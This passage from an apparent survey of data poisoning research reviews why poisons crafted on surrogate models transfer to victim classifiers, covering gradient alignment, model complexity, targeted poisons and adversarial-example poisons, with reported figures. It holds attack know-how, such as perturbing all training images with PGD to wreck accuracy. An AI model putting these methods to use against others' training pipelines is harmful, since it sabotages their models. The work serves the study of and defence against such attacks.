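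The least-squares example shows how much the length of training can affect whether poison transfers. Both learners start at $w = (1, 1)$, with the poison at the origin. Their weights stay at $(1, 1)$ at every step, so the learners remain the same function and have identical input gradients. With a step size of 0.1, the cosine between their poisoning gradients is 1 after one step, 0.58 after five, 0.06 after ten and $-0.30$ after twenty, before settling at $-0.6$. In the first step only the poison's direct effect counts, and it is the same for both learners. The influence of the other training data accumulates later, particularly in the flat direction, where the learners differ most. The same poison would therefore transfer perfectly if both learners stopped after one step, but backfire if they trained to convergence.

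In a real network, the path also varies from run to run because the starting weights are random and each training step usually uses a small random batch of examples. $M_t$ is zero whenever the poison is not in the batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that we should treat an example's influence as a change in the distribution of trained models. In a simple regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions much more variable across runs. A poison could likewise work in some runs and fail in others, and then an alignment measured between one surrogate run and one victim run would poorly estimate how often the poison transfers.

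Training in stages needs the step-by-step form too. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that an influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for every stage. This may not be true, because a network may partly forget its earlier data. The step-by-step derivative accounts for when an example appeared, the order of the stages and the choice of optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). But it requires storing the parameters from every step, which is impractical for large models, although less demanding approximations exist.

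### Which updates data can produce

Both forms of the poisoning gradient describe how the parameters respond to a small change in the poison. They do not show which parameter changes an attacker could cause with any choice of data. A deep network usually has far more parameters than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so the gradients that images can produce cover only a small part of the directions in which the parameters could move.

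*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this limit by comparing poisoning with attacks in which a participant in shared training submits arbitrary gradients. It describes three nested sets, from largest to smallest: every possible gradient, the gradients that some unrestricted input and label could produce, and the gradients that valid images with valid labels could produce. A harmful gradient may lie outside both smaller sets, and then no poison can reproduce it exactly.

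One experiment tested how much an attack weakens when its gradients must come from valid images. The images were optimized so that their gradients matched harmful ones as closely as possible. To favor the attacker, the setup included access to the victim's weights and allowed new poisons at every training step. On CIFAR-10, freely chosen gradients reduced a small convolutional network to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, even when they made up only 1% of each batch. Valid images at the same 1% level sometimes did comparable damage. The most effective of three kinds of poison made training diverge in three of four runs, while the other two slowed it slightly at most. The attack was weaker when the images also had to be close to real ones.

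The result also depended on the optimizer. The three-in-four failure rate was for plain stochastic gradient descent. When the network trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update using the recent sizes of the gradients, arbitrary gradients still reduced it to guessing, but the poisoned images did not. In one case with 20% poison, the poisoned images delayed the network's best validation accuracy from epoch 4 to epoch 34 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lowered it from 67.1% to 61.2%. The same poisons could therefore affect a surrogate and a victim differently even if the two networks differed only in their optimizer. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test transfer, and they leave using a surrogate's weights in place of the victim's to future work. Their results concern the attacker's best case, which limits what any transferred poison could do.

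In some settings the restriction disappears. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that every gradient attack reduces to data poisoning in certain systems of personalized federated learning, where participants train their own models together without pooling their data. The proof requires a guarantee that a participant with enough honest data obtains an accurate model. Ordinary deep networks have no such guarantee, so for them the question remains empirical.

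A related limit concerns the parameters at the end of training. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a set of parameters $w$ reachable if some poison cancels the gradient of the clean data there:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon_d \, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0,$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient and $\varepsilon_d$ is the amount of poison relative to clean data. For least squares with unrestricted inputs and labels, a single example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so any amount of poison is enough to reach any parameters. Logistic regression is different. The inner product of a poison's gradient with $w$ can never fall below about $-0.28$, because the loss flattens out once the classifier is confidently right. If the clean gradient's inner product with $w$ is 0.14, the attacker needs at least half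 as much poison as clean data, however cleverly the attacker designs it.

For neural networks, passing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for success. Lu and colleagues took damaging parameters from another method, which overwrites a model's parameters directly, and calculated how much poison would be needed to reach them through training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 1.29 times the amount of clean data. This estimate uses the two-class version of the threshold, which they found more informative; the proven ten-class bound is about four times lower. Overwriting the parameters had lowered the network's accuracy by 21.69 percentage points. Poison in the estimated amount lowered it by 19.98 points, and poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered it by 13.73. A weak result on a victim may therefore have nothing to do with the surrogate, since the same limit would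 apply to a poison of the same size computed on the victim itself.

The work of Lu and colleagues also contains a formula that gives shared features a possible role in poisoning. In a network whose last layer is a weight matrix $W$, the gradient that an example $(x, y)$ produces in that matrix is

$$\varphi(x) \, (p - y)^{\top},$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the input, $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With 512 features and ten classes, the matrix has 5,120 entries, but one example's push on all of them is determined by its 512 feature values and ten prediction errors. If two networks compute similar features from a poison and make similar errors on it, it pushes their last layers in similar directions. Those features need not predict anything in natural data. They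 also need to be similar while the poison is still acting, because as a network learns to fit the poison, $p$ approaches $y$ and the push fades.

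## Experiments on linear models, kernel machines and small networks

Only experiments can show how well the three explanations hold when attackers add many poisons and move them far. Demontis and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison of evasion and poisoning, testing both with the same three measures, many of the same learners and some of the same images.

### The design of the comparison

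Four learning algorithms served as surrogates for poisoning. Three are linear: the linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes; logistic regression; and ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. The fourth is a kernel machine, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Each had a complex version with weak regularization and a simple version with strong regularization. The victims were these eight models, two random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), two small fully connected neural networks and a convolutional network.

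The training set contained 500 clean images of 8s and 9s and up to 125 poisons, which at most made up 20% of the set. Demontis and colleagues computed the validation loss on another 1,000 images and measured the victim's error on 1,000 more. A second dataset contained photographs of six well-known people, and the task was to tell the most photographed one from the other five. It used 300 images each for training, validation and testing. All figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

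The evasion experiments used the same digits, plus Android malware, but they differed from the poisoning experiments in more than the attack. The digit classifiers were trained on 5,900 images instead of 500, the surrogates also included neural networks, and the "simple" logistic classifier was a hundred times less regularized than the one in the poisoning experiments.

### Complex victims suffer more

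The prediction about victims held up well for poisoning. An attacker with full access to the victim and the smallest of three evasion budgets raised the complex linear SVM's error to 96% and the simple one's to 19%. With the same access and 5% poison, the errors were 30% and 6%, compared with 4% on clean data. For all four learners, the complex version had larger poisoning gradients and was harmed significantly more by poison on the digits. On the faces, the difference was significant for all but logistic regression ($p = 0.10$).

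More poison closed some of these gaps. When poison made up 20% of the digits training set, both ridge classifiers reached 32% error, and the two logistic classifiers reached 31% and 28%. The linear SVMs stayed far apart, at 34% and 9%. Gradient size measures the effect of a small first step, so it is unsurprisingly less informative with this much poison.

### Which surrogates work best

For evasion, simple surrogates were clearly better. At the middle budget, a complex linear SVM had an error of 27% on adversarial examples from another complex linear SVM trained on different images, but 80% on examples from a simple one. The simple version of each learner was the better surrogate against both versions of that learner, in all ten comparisons. In the malware experiments at the largest budget, examples from the simple version also transferred better on average for every learner.

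Poisoning gave a different result. The table shows the victims' average error under attacks from each surrogate, with the complex version first and the simple version second. The evasion column uses the middle budget, and the poisoning columns use 20% poison.

| Surrogate | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, digits | Poisoning, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% / 69% | 11% / 6% | 25% / 26% |
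| Logistic regression | 31% / 51% | 13% / 17% | 35% / 38% |
| Ridge regression | 21% / 43% | 15% / 17% | 34% / 34% |
| RBF SVM | 57% / 68% | 13% / 10% | 29% / 28% |

On the digits, poisoning transferred better from the simpler surrogate for logistic and ridge models, but worse for both kinds of SVM. All four differences are statistically significant. For the SVMs, the surrogate with the higher loss variability $V$ transferred better, the reverse of what the complexity explanation predicts.

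Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate for poisoning is generally one whose complexity matches the victim's. This pattern is clearest for the SVMs. With 20% poison, the complex RBF victim reached 42% error under poisons from the complex RBF surrogate and 10% under poisons from the simple one. The simple RBF victim reached 4% error under poisons from the complex surrogate and 13% under poisons from the simple one. With 10% poison, when the surrogate and victim were the same type of learner, the surrogate of matching complexity was the better one in seven of eight comparisons.

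Matching is only a tendency, however, and Demontis and colleagues acknowledge an exception. With 20% poison, the strongest transferred attack on every linear victim, complex or simple, came from the simple logistic or simple ridge surrogate. The complexity explanation may therefore still partly hold, at least among linear models under heavy poisoning.

On the face data, none of the four differences between complex and simple surrogates was significant, with $p$-values from 0.11 to 0.75. Demontis and colleagues suspect that the small training sets are the reason. Averaging over all victims can also hide a difference if each surrogate works best on victims of its own kind. The complex and simple linear SVMs had nearly equal averages, but the complex one raised the complex SVM victim's error to 47%, against 23% for the simple one. On the simple SVM victim, the complex surrogate reached 19% and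 the simple one 30%. The test was also weak, since with ten splits even an 8-to-2 result gives a $p$-value of 0.11.

According to the theory, an attacker does best with a simple surrogate against a complex victim. The complex RBF victim is a hard test of this claim. It was the most vulnerable of the eight victims to a full-access attack with 20% poison, which raised its error to 37%. Poisons from the simple logistic and simple ridge surrogates raised its error from 3% to 4%. In evasion attacks at the middle budget, the same two kinds of surrogate raised this kind of victim's error to 25% and 15%.

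Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to the stability of the poisoning objective. For most classifiers, this objective varies little when the surrogate's training set changes, so a simpler surrogate has little variability to remove, and alignment matters more. This explanation is plausible because the poisoning objective averages the loss over many validation examples, so chance effects on single examples partly cancel. The objective for a targeted poison with only one chosen input might be less stable, because it lacks this averaging.

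Low variability can explain why simplicity stops helping, but not why the simple SVMs were *worse* surrogates. They may have been worse because they were so hard to poison. Even with full access, 20% poison raised the error of the simple linear SVM only to 9% and that of the simple RBF SVM to 14%, so poisons computed on them may have done too little damage for much to transfer. The simple logistic and ridge classifiers, which were good surrogates, were almost as easy to poison as their complex versions. The linear formula doesn't account for this effect because the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. But four learners on one dataset are weak evidence, and the pattern is less clear on the faces.

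### How much alignment explains

Alignment of poisoning gradients correlated with transfer, as the alignment explanation predicts when adapted to poisoning, but much more weakly than for evasion. Demontis and colleagues again measured transfer by the ratio of transferred to full-access error. The correlation was 0.91 on digits and 0.69 on malware for evasion, and 0.31 on both digits and faces for poisoning. A linear fit therefore accounts for 83% and 48% of the variation in transfer for evasion and about 10% for poisoning (the squares of the correlations).

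Both poisoning correlations were statistically significant ($p = 0.01$) and in the predicted direction, and Demontis and colleagues take them as confirmation of the theory. But the 64 surrogate-victim pairs combine only eight kinds of model, so they are not independent observations, and correlations this weak leave most of the differences in transfer unexplained.

Alignment predicted the similarity of poisons crafted against two models better than it predicted the damage those poisons did. Its correlation with the similarity of the poison perturbations was 0.65 on digits and 0.45 on faces. For evasion, the corresponding correlations were 0.99 on digits and 0.91 on malware.

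Some of that loss may arise because the cosine describes the gradients only at the poisons' starting positions. The error ratio is also imprecise when a full-access attack raises error only slightly. The simple linear SVM had 4% error on clean digits and 7% under a full-access attack with 10% poison, so a harmless poison would still have a ratio of 0.57. Against the complex linear SVM, it would have a ratio of 0.12. This adds variation to the ratio that is unrelated to the angle between gradients.

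Some poisoning results also directly contradict the linear formula, under which an attack built on a surrogate cannot do more damage than one built on the victim itself. With 20% poison, the surrogate attack did more damage in 15 of the 64 digit combinations. The gap was largest for the simple linear SVM, whose error reached 9% when the attack was built on the victim and 26% when it was built on the simple logistic surrogate. In the evasion experiments on digits, no surrogate attack did more damage than one built on the victim.

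Demontis and colleagues suggest that an attacker's search can reach a better solution on a smoother surrogate than on the victim's own uneven objective. If so, smoothness matters for poisoning because it helps the search, even where resampling the training data barely changes the objective.

The experiments relate the transfer of poisons only to poisoning gradients, so they can't show whether the same models' input gradients would have predicted it better or worse. They therefore don't distinguish between the two versions of the alignment explanation.

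### Networks and forests as victims

These poisoning experiments use neural networks only as victims. On the digits, poison from simple linear surrogates had almost no effect on them. With 20% poison from the simple logistic surrogate, the two fully connected networks had errors of 5% and 4%, compared with 4% on clean data, and the convolutional network improved slightly. Poison from the same surrogate raised the complex linear SVM's error to 40%. Poison from the complex linear SVM harmed the networks more, raising their errors to between 10% and 12%.

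Demontis and colleagues suggest that a high-capacity model can fit strange training points without changing its predictions elsewhere. Poisons from simple surrogates do look strange, because the attacker has to distort the images visibly to affect such models. But the results on face images are evidence against this as a general explanation. Poisons from simple surrogates were visibly distorted there too, yet those from the simple logistic classifier roughly doubled the error of the fully connected networks, from 16% and 17% to 33%.

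Evasion attacks raised the error of random forests far more than poisoning did. On the digits, even the smallest evasion budget gave them errors between 42% and 54%. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. With 20% poison in the training data, the forests' error stayed at 5% or 6%. The theory relies on gradients, which forests don't have, but these results still show that a model can be fragile to changes in its inputs and stable under changes in its training data.

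### Small networks as surrogates

An earlier experiment did use neural networks as surrogates. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) computed the poisoning gradient by following the training run step by step, running gradient descent in reverse to avoid storing every intermediate set of parameters. They attacked spam and ransomware detectors with 100 training examples each, and added up to 20 poisoning examples. The attacker knew the training data but not the learner, which was logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier that minimizes squared error) or a network with ten hidden neurons.

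Poisons computed on either linear learner did about as much damage to the other as to the learner they were computed on. They harmed the network less, though still noticeably, and poisons computed on the network had much less effect on the linear learners. This asymmetry fits the complexity explanation, since the simpler surrogates transferred better than the complex one. Differences in training data can't explain it, because the surrogate and victim were trained on the same data.

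Muñoz-González and colleagues then tried a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters on images of three digits, adding ten poisons to 1,000 training images. Poisons that raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3% had no effect on the convolutional network. Poisons computed on the convolutional network raised logistic regression's error no more than randomly changed labels did. The second result is weak evidence about transfer, because those poisons barely harmed the network they were computed on.

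### Targeted poisons

Demontis and colleagues consider availability poisons much harder to transfer than targeted ones, which need to change only a few predictions. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues had already measured targeted poisoning and evasion in the same study, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). Their FAIL model describes attackers by what they know of the victim's features, algorithm and training instances, and by which features they can change (their leverage).

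The image experiments used a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. With full access, 80% of evasion attempts succeeded. The success rate on the victim fell to 10% when the surrogate had one hidden layer fewer than the victim, and to 20% when it had half as many neurons in its fully connected hidden layers. These changes had little effect on targeted poisons, which succeeded 74% of the time with full access, 68% with the shallower surrogate and 72% with the narrower one.

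This attack alters correctly labelled images so that a hidden layer of the surrogate represents them more like the chosen input, rather than following a poisoning gradient. It therefore depends on whether the surrogate and victim place the same images close together, and Suciu and colleagues conclude that both smaller networks approximated those distances accurately. This supports a broad shared-feature explanation, in which the features need not be fragile or even predictive.

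The comparison may overstate how much better poisoning transfers than evasion. The evasion method changes a few influential pixels at a time until the surrogate's label flips. Demontis and colleagues note that evasion attacks that barely cross the boundary transfer worse than those that aim for high confidence, so a stronger evasion attack might have narrowed the gap.

Suciu and colleagues also poisoned a linear SVM that detects Android malware. With full access, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Of the poisons crafted on a surrogate with different regularization, 48% would have worked on the victim, and 42% would have with a linear surrogate trained by a different algorithm. Using only the poisons that seemed to work on the surrogate would have lowered the attacker's success rates to 35% and 33%, because many of the discarded poisons would have worked on the victim. The mismatch in regularization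 therefore had little effect on how well these targeted poisons worked and a larger effect on the attacker's ability to predict which ones would work.

Missing features and different training data mattered far more. Poisons made with a surrogate that had 60% of the malware features worked in only 13% of attempts. When the surrogate had all the features but was trained on applications from a separate sample, the poisons worked in 24% of attempts with about 8,500 applications and 39% with about 44,000. Suciu and colleagues infer that a poison depends heavily on the other examples in the training set. The poisoning gradient also depends on those examples through its inverse Hessian, although this attack never computes the inverse Hessian.

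Some poisons that worked on the attacker's own copy of the network failed on the victim, even though both had the same architecture and training data. In the full-access image experiment, 78% of the poisons worked on the attacker's copy, but only 70% worked on both networks. Suciu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to nondeterminism in the software, which changed the order in which the networks processed training examples.

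## Training networks on adversarial examples

The poisons that Muñoz-González and colleagues computed on a convolutional network in 2017 barely harmed that network. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of much larger networks to below chance, with a method that ignores the victim's training. They computed ordinary evasion attacks on a trained network, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks on the altered images. This is the strongest evidence from data poisoning for shared non-robust features.

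### The attack and its effect

The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and then freezes its parameters $\hat{w}$. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta_i$ that raises the surrogate's loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i \hat{\ell}(y_i, x_i + \delta_i, \hat{w}).$$

The search no longer includes the training run that made the two-level problem so hard. Fowl and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They searched with 250 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss and brings it back within the limit whenever it goes over. In a class-targeted variant, the attacker pushes all images of one class towards the same wrong class.

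This attacker alters every training image, whereas the attackers in the previous experiments controlled at most a fifth of the training set. Fowl and colleagues imagine a company that publishes its users' photographs and wants to make the photographs useless for training.

A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.56% accuracy. It reached only 6.25% when trained on untargeted poisons made with another ResNet-18, compared with 90.52% when trained on images with random noise of the same size. Four other architectures trained on the poisons reached between 6.11% and 10.98%, although the attacker used no knowledge of their design, starting weights or training procedure. These results may overstate the untargeted attack's typical strength, which depends on where the search starts, because they come from one of the better poisoned datasets. The class-targeted attack was more stable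 and left all five architectures between 6.22% and 7.25%.

Accuracies of 6% or 7% are lower than random guessing would give, which suggests the errors are systematic. The victims did learn their training data. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisons correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

### What the altered images teach

Fowl and colleagues attribute the errors to non-robust features, as the shared-feature explanation would predict. An adversarial dog image that the surrogate classifies as a cat contains non-robust cat features but is labeled "dog". The victim learns to associate those features with dogs, so it misclassifies clean cat images as dogs.

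Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, work this out for a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\eta$ is small. All the features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean, so its weights are $(1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$. An attacker who can move each feature by $2\eta$ can turn the weak means from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$, and the best classifier for the altered data then has weights $(1, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$. On clean data its score, multiplied by the label, has mean $1 - d\eta^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}$, which gives the accuracy

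$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and 30,000 weak features, a classifier trained on clean data is right 97.7% of the time, while the same learner trained on the altered data is right only 15.9% of the time. Each weak feature has little effect alone, but their combined effect outweighs that of the strong feature. Random shifts of the same size don't change the average of each weak feature, so they hardly change the classifier. This matches the small effect of random noise on the real networks.

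### Confused classes and corrected labels

The explanation predicts which mistakes the victims will make. For class-targeted poisons, Fowl and colleagues compared the surrogate's labels for the perturbed images with a new victim network's labels for clean test images. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes in opposite directions, so if the surrogate mistook perturbed dogs for cats, the victim mistook clean cats for dogs.

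Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had already derived this attack from the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. In that experiment, a network trained on images perturbed towards the next class, and labelled as that class, classified 43.7% of clean images correctly. Renaming the labels doesn't affect training. Moving every label back by one class therefore gives the training images their correct labels again, and the network now assigns 43.7% of clean images to the class before the true one, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. For poisons made by a fixed rule, the matching confusions and the success of relabelling are the same finding, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

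Fowl and colleagues' own relabelling results add evidence because they used untargeted poisons, whose wrong class varies from image to image. Without changing the images, giving each poison the class that the surrogate predicted for it raised the ResNet-18 victim's clean accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%. Using the surrogate's full class probabilities as labels instead raised it to 75.69%.

That recovery can also be read differently, because the new labels come from a trained network and so carry information about its decision boundaries whatever the images contain. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Wallace regards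 both this result and that of Ilyas and colleagues as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

To test for this, Fowl and colleagues used the surrogate to label images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained new networks on them. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10, far below the 78.98% from relabelled poisons. But 30.19% is still three times the rate of guessing, and GoogLeNet reached 40.71%, so the surrogate's labels evidently carry some information without the perturbations. The control may understate how much information they carry, because house numbers are so unlike CIFAR-10 images.

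Visible features may also have contributed. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled data, using only features that small perturbations cannot reverse. Its accuracy was 23.5% when the wrong labels were random, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, when they followed a fixed rule. Untargeted poisoning moves each image toward a wrong class that is easy to reach, which may often be one the image already resembles. The confusions under class-targeted poisoning are therefore better evidence for fragile features than the 78.98% is, because the visible content there consistently conflicts with the class that the perturbation indicates.

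In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabelled the class-targeted poisons and removed every image of a cat. The trained network could still classify clean cats, despite never having seen one, because images of another class carried the cat patterns and the label "cat". It failed on frogs because only the removed cat images had carried frog patterns. It was more likely to label clean frogs "truck", the label it had seen on perturbed frog images. The network had apparently also learned what frogs look like, and relied on this when it had learned no fragile patterns for them.

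ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, provides a less direct test. The untargeted attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted attack lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push images into relatively few classes, so the added patterns do not help distinguish the training labels and the victim network does not use them. We would expect this if the harm depends on a consistent link between pattern and label.

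Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on freshly perturbed versions of its own inputs, restored accuracy to 83.01%. This fits the explanation based on fragile features, since such training discourages reliance on them, but Tao and colleagues prove a more general result. The attacker can change each image only by a limited amount, so every clean image lies within that distance of its altered copy. A learner that keeps its worst-case loss low within that distance of the altered copies therefore also keeps its loss low on the clean images. The proof does not depend on features, so it would apply equally to a poison made of meaningless patterns.

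### Adversarial examples without useful features

If the fragile features do the damage, then adversarial examples that lack them should make poor poisons, however well they fool the surrogate. Nakkiran built such examples in 2019, for a different purpose. The usual targeted attack lowers the surrogate's loss for a wrong class $t$. Nakkiran added a second term, the average loss of ten other ResNet-18s for the true class $y$:

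$$\min_{x'} \; \hat{\ell}(t, x', \hat{w}) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell(y, x', w_i).$$

The search must find a change that misleads the surrogate without affecting the other ten networks. Such changes were easy to find, and they did not fool newly trained networks either.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of example. He labelled the images with their target classes, but the table shows his results converted, by the renaming argument, into those of a poisoning attack with correct labels. "Shifted class" means the class whose images the attack had perturbed towards the true class.

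| Training images | Fool the surrogate | Fool a new network | Victim gives the correct class on clean images | Victim gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, per-pixel budget | 99.6% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| Non-transferring, per-pixel budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary PGD, Euclidean budget | 99.9% | 82.5% | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 70.8% | 2.8% |

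Ordinary adversarial examples and non-transferring ones both fool the surrogate almost every time. A victim trained on the ordinary ones reaches only 40.4% or 27.3% accuracy, while one trained on the non-transferring ones reaches more than 70%. So fooling a fixed model is not enough to make an image a strong poison, and the examples that fail to transfer as evasion attacks are also the weaker poisons. They still do some harm, since clean training would give well over 90%.

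Nakkiran uses the term "bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one trained network, and showed that they can arise even when the data have no fragile features. He trained a ResNet-18 to separate nearly black images from nearly white ones, a task that a simple linear rule solves robustly, but with a tenth of the training labels wrong. Once the network had fitted those labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its predictions on almost every test image, although the two classes differed by about 2 at each pixel.

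Ilyas and his co-authors accept the result in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but say they never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them. They count his examples as support for their account of transfer, because his dataset fell on the existing trend line when they added it to their earlier comparison of five architectures.

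The reply also answers the objection that distillation explains everything. The labels on Nakkiran's images agreed with the surrogate's predictions, as they did for the ordinary ones, yet networks trained on his images learned almost nothing about the true classes. Labels from a trained network are therefore not enough to teach the true classes, and the perturbation must contain something other networks can use. This is a better control than the house numbers because the underlying images are from CIFAR-10.

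It doesn't show what that something is. Nakkiran's search removes whatever ten ResNet-18s respond to, and the networks he then trained were also ResNet-18s. They could all respond to a pattern because it predicts the class in natural data or because they share an architecture. The data is the more likely source, since Fowl and colleagues' poisoning transferred to five victim architectures, though all five are convolutional networks.

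Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced Nakkiran's finding and tested how the two kinds of example respond to the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes commonly applied to training images. After such changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, while non-transferring examples kept it 3.9% of the time and the attacked network mostly returned to the true class. Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks would thus make poor poisons for a victim trained with these changes, because the victim doesn't respond to them and the changes usually disable them anyway.

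Crawford and colleagues also found that weak attacks produce a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger ones mostly use features. That would help explain why halving Fowl and colleagues' perturbation budget left the ResNet-18 victim with 40.14% accuracy instead of 6.25%, although smaller perturbations would do less harm on most accounts. Crawford and colleagues measured feature use by testing transfer to four retrained copies of the network, so their results can't show independently that features cause transfer.

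### Some attacks make much better poisons

Fowl and colleagues compared several ways of computing the perturbations, with the same budget and surrogate architecture. With PGD and the usual loss, the ResNet-18 victim had reached 6.25% accuracy. It reached 48.40% when they replaced that loss with Carlini and Wagner's, which rewards scoring a wrong class above the correct one. It reached 76.35% with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and 83.26% with an attack that moves the surrogate's internal representation of an image as far as possible from the original.

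They do not report how often each attack fooled the surrogate, and a one-step attack may simply have failed more often. The results for different numbers of PGD steps are better evidence. Victim accuracy fell from 16.53% at 50 steps to 9.87% at 100 and 6.25% at 250. Nakkiran's targeted attack, with the same budget, had fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.6% of images after ten steps, so 50 steps were probably enough to fool the surrogate on nearly all images. The extra steps could still strengthen the wrong class's patterns in images that the surrogate already misclassified.

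The poor result of the representation attack fits this reading, because the attack moves an image away from its own class without moving it towards any particular other class, so a victim has little to mislearn. The feature account does less to explain why two of these attacks harmed GoogLeNet more than ResNet-18, the surrogate's own architecture. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 19.25% under the Carlini-Wagner poisons and 47.50% under FGSM, about 29 points below ResNet-18's in both cases. If similarity to the surrogate determined transfer, ResNet-18 should have had the lowest accuracy.

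### Clean images cancel the effect

The attack is strong only when almost none of the victim's training data is clean. When Fowl and colleagues left a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images unaltered and poisoned the rest, the victim reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% for a network trained on the clean tenth alone, so adding the poisons helped slightly. With half of the images clean, the victim reached 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for a network trained on the clean half alone. On ImageNet, the poisons also helped slightly when a tenth of the data was clean (47.81% against 45.18%) and hurt slightly when half of it was (61.20% against 62.79%).

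The Gaussian example does not predict this. If a tenth of its data is clean, each weak feature still has an average of $-0.8\eta y$, so a linear classifier would still give the weak features the wrong sign. In the case with 30,000 weak features, a least-squares fit would classify about 45% of clean inputs correctly. The real networks did far better, perhaps because they can learn to treat altered and unaltered images differently, which a linear model cannot do. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing both which features the poisons contain and how the victim network fits them alongside clean examples that conflict with them.

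The clean images probably have to belong to the class in question. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others unchanged. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%. Nearly all the training images were clean, but none of the clean ones showed the people the attack was meant to protect.

### Why the attacker could ignore the victim's training

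The two-level search has to account for how the unaltered data affect the victim's parameters. When the attacker alters all the training data, no clean data counteract the poison, so what the victim learns depends mainly on which patterns accompany which labels, and the attacker sets those directly.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who perturbs the Gaussian data against a fixed classifier. A surrogate trained on clean data has positive weights on all the features, so the change that most raises its loss shifts every feature against the label by the full budget. With a budget of $2\eta$, this reverses all the weak features in one step. Any surrogate whose weights have the same signs gives exactly the same poison, however it was trained. The attacker can therefore find the poison using a model that has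 learned the natural features, without the two-level search.

The same example shows why the alignment explanation, taken literally, fails here. Each model's weights set the direction of its input gradient. The clean surrogate's weights are $(1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$ and the poisoned victim's are close to $(1, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$, so with 30,000 weak features their cosine is about $-0.5$. The poison works *because* it turns the victim's input gradient against the surrogate's. Aligned input gradients can still matter as a sign that the victim would have learned the same features from clean data. Fowl and colleagues measured neither input gradients nor poisoning gradients, so their results do not show how well either would have predicted the damage.

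An exact solution to the two-level problem would be at least as harmful to the victim it was computed for as any other poison within the budget, so the results do not count against the formulation itself. But attackers of deep networks can only approximate that solution. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, an approximation that matches the poisons' training gradients to a harmful direction left the ResNet-18 at 53.67% accuracy, and the shortcut of ignoring the victim's training worked much better. The shortcut loses this advantage when clean images of every class remain in the training set, because whether the poison has any effect then depends on how the victim responds to the mixture, which the shortcut does not take into account.

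## Poisons built from artificial patterns

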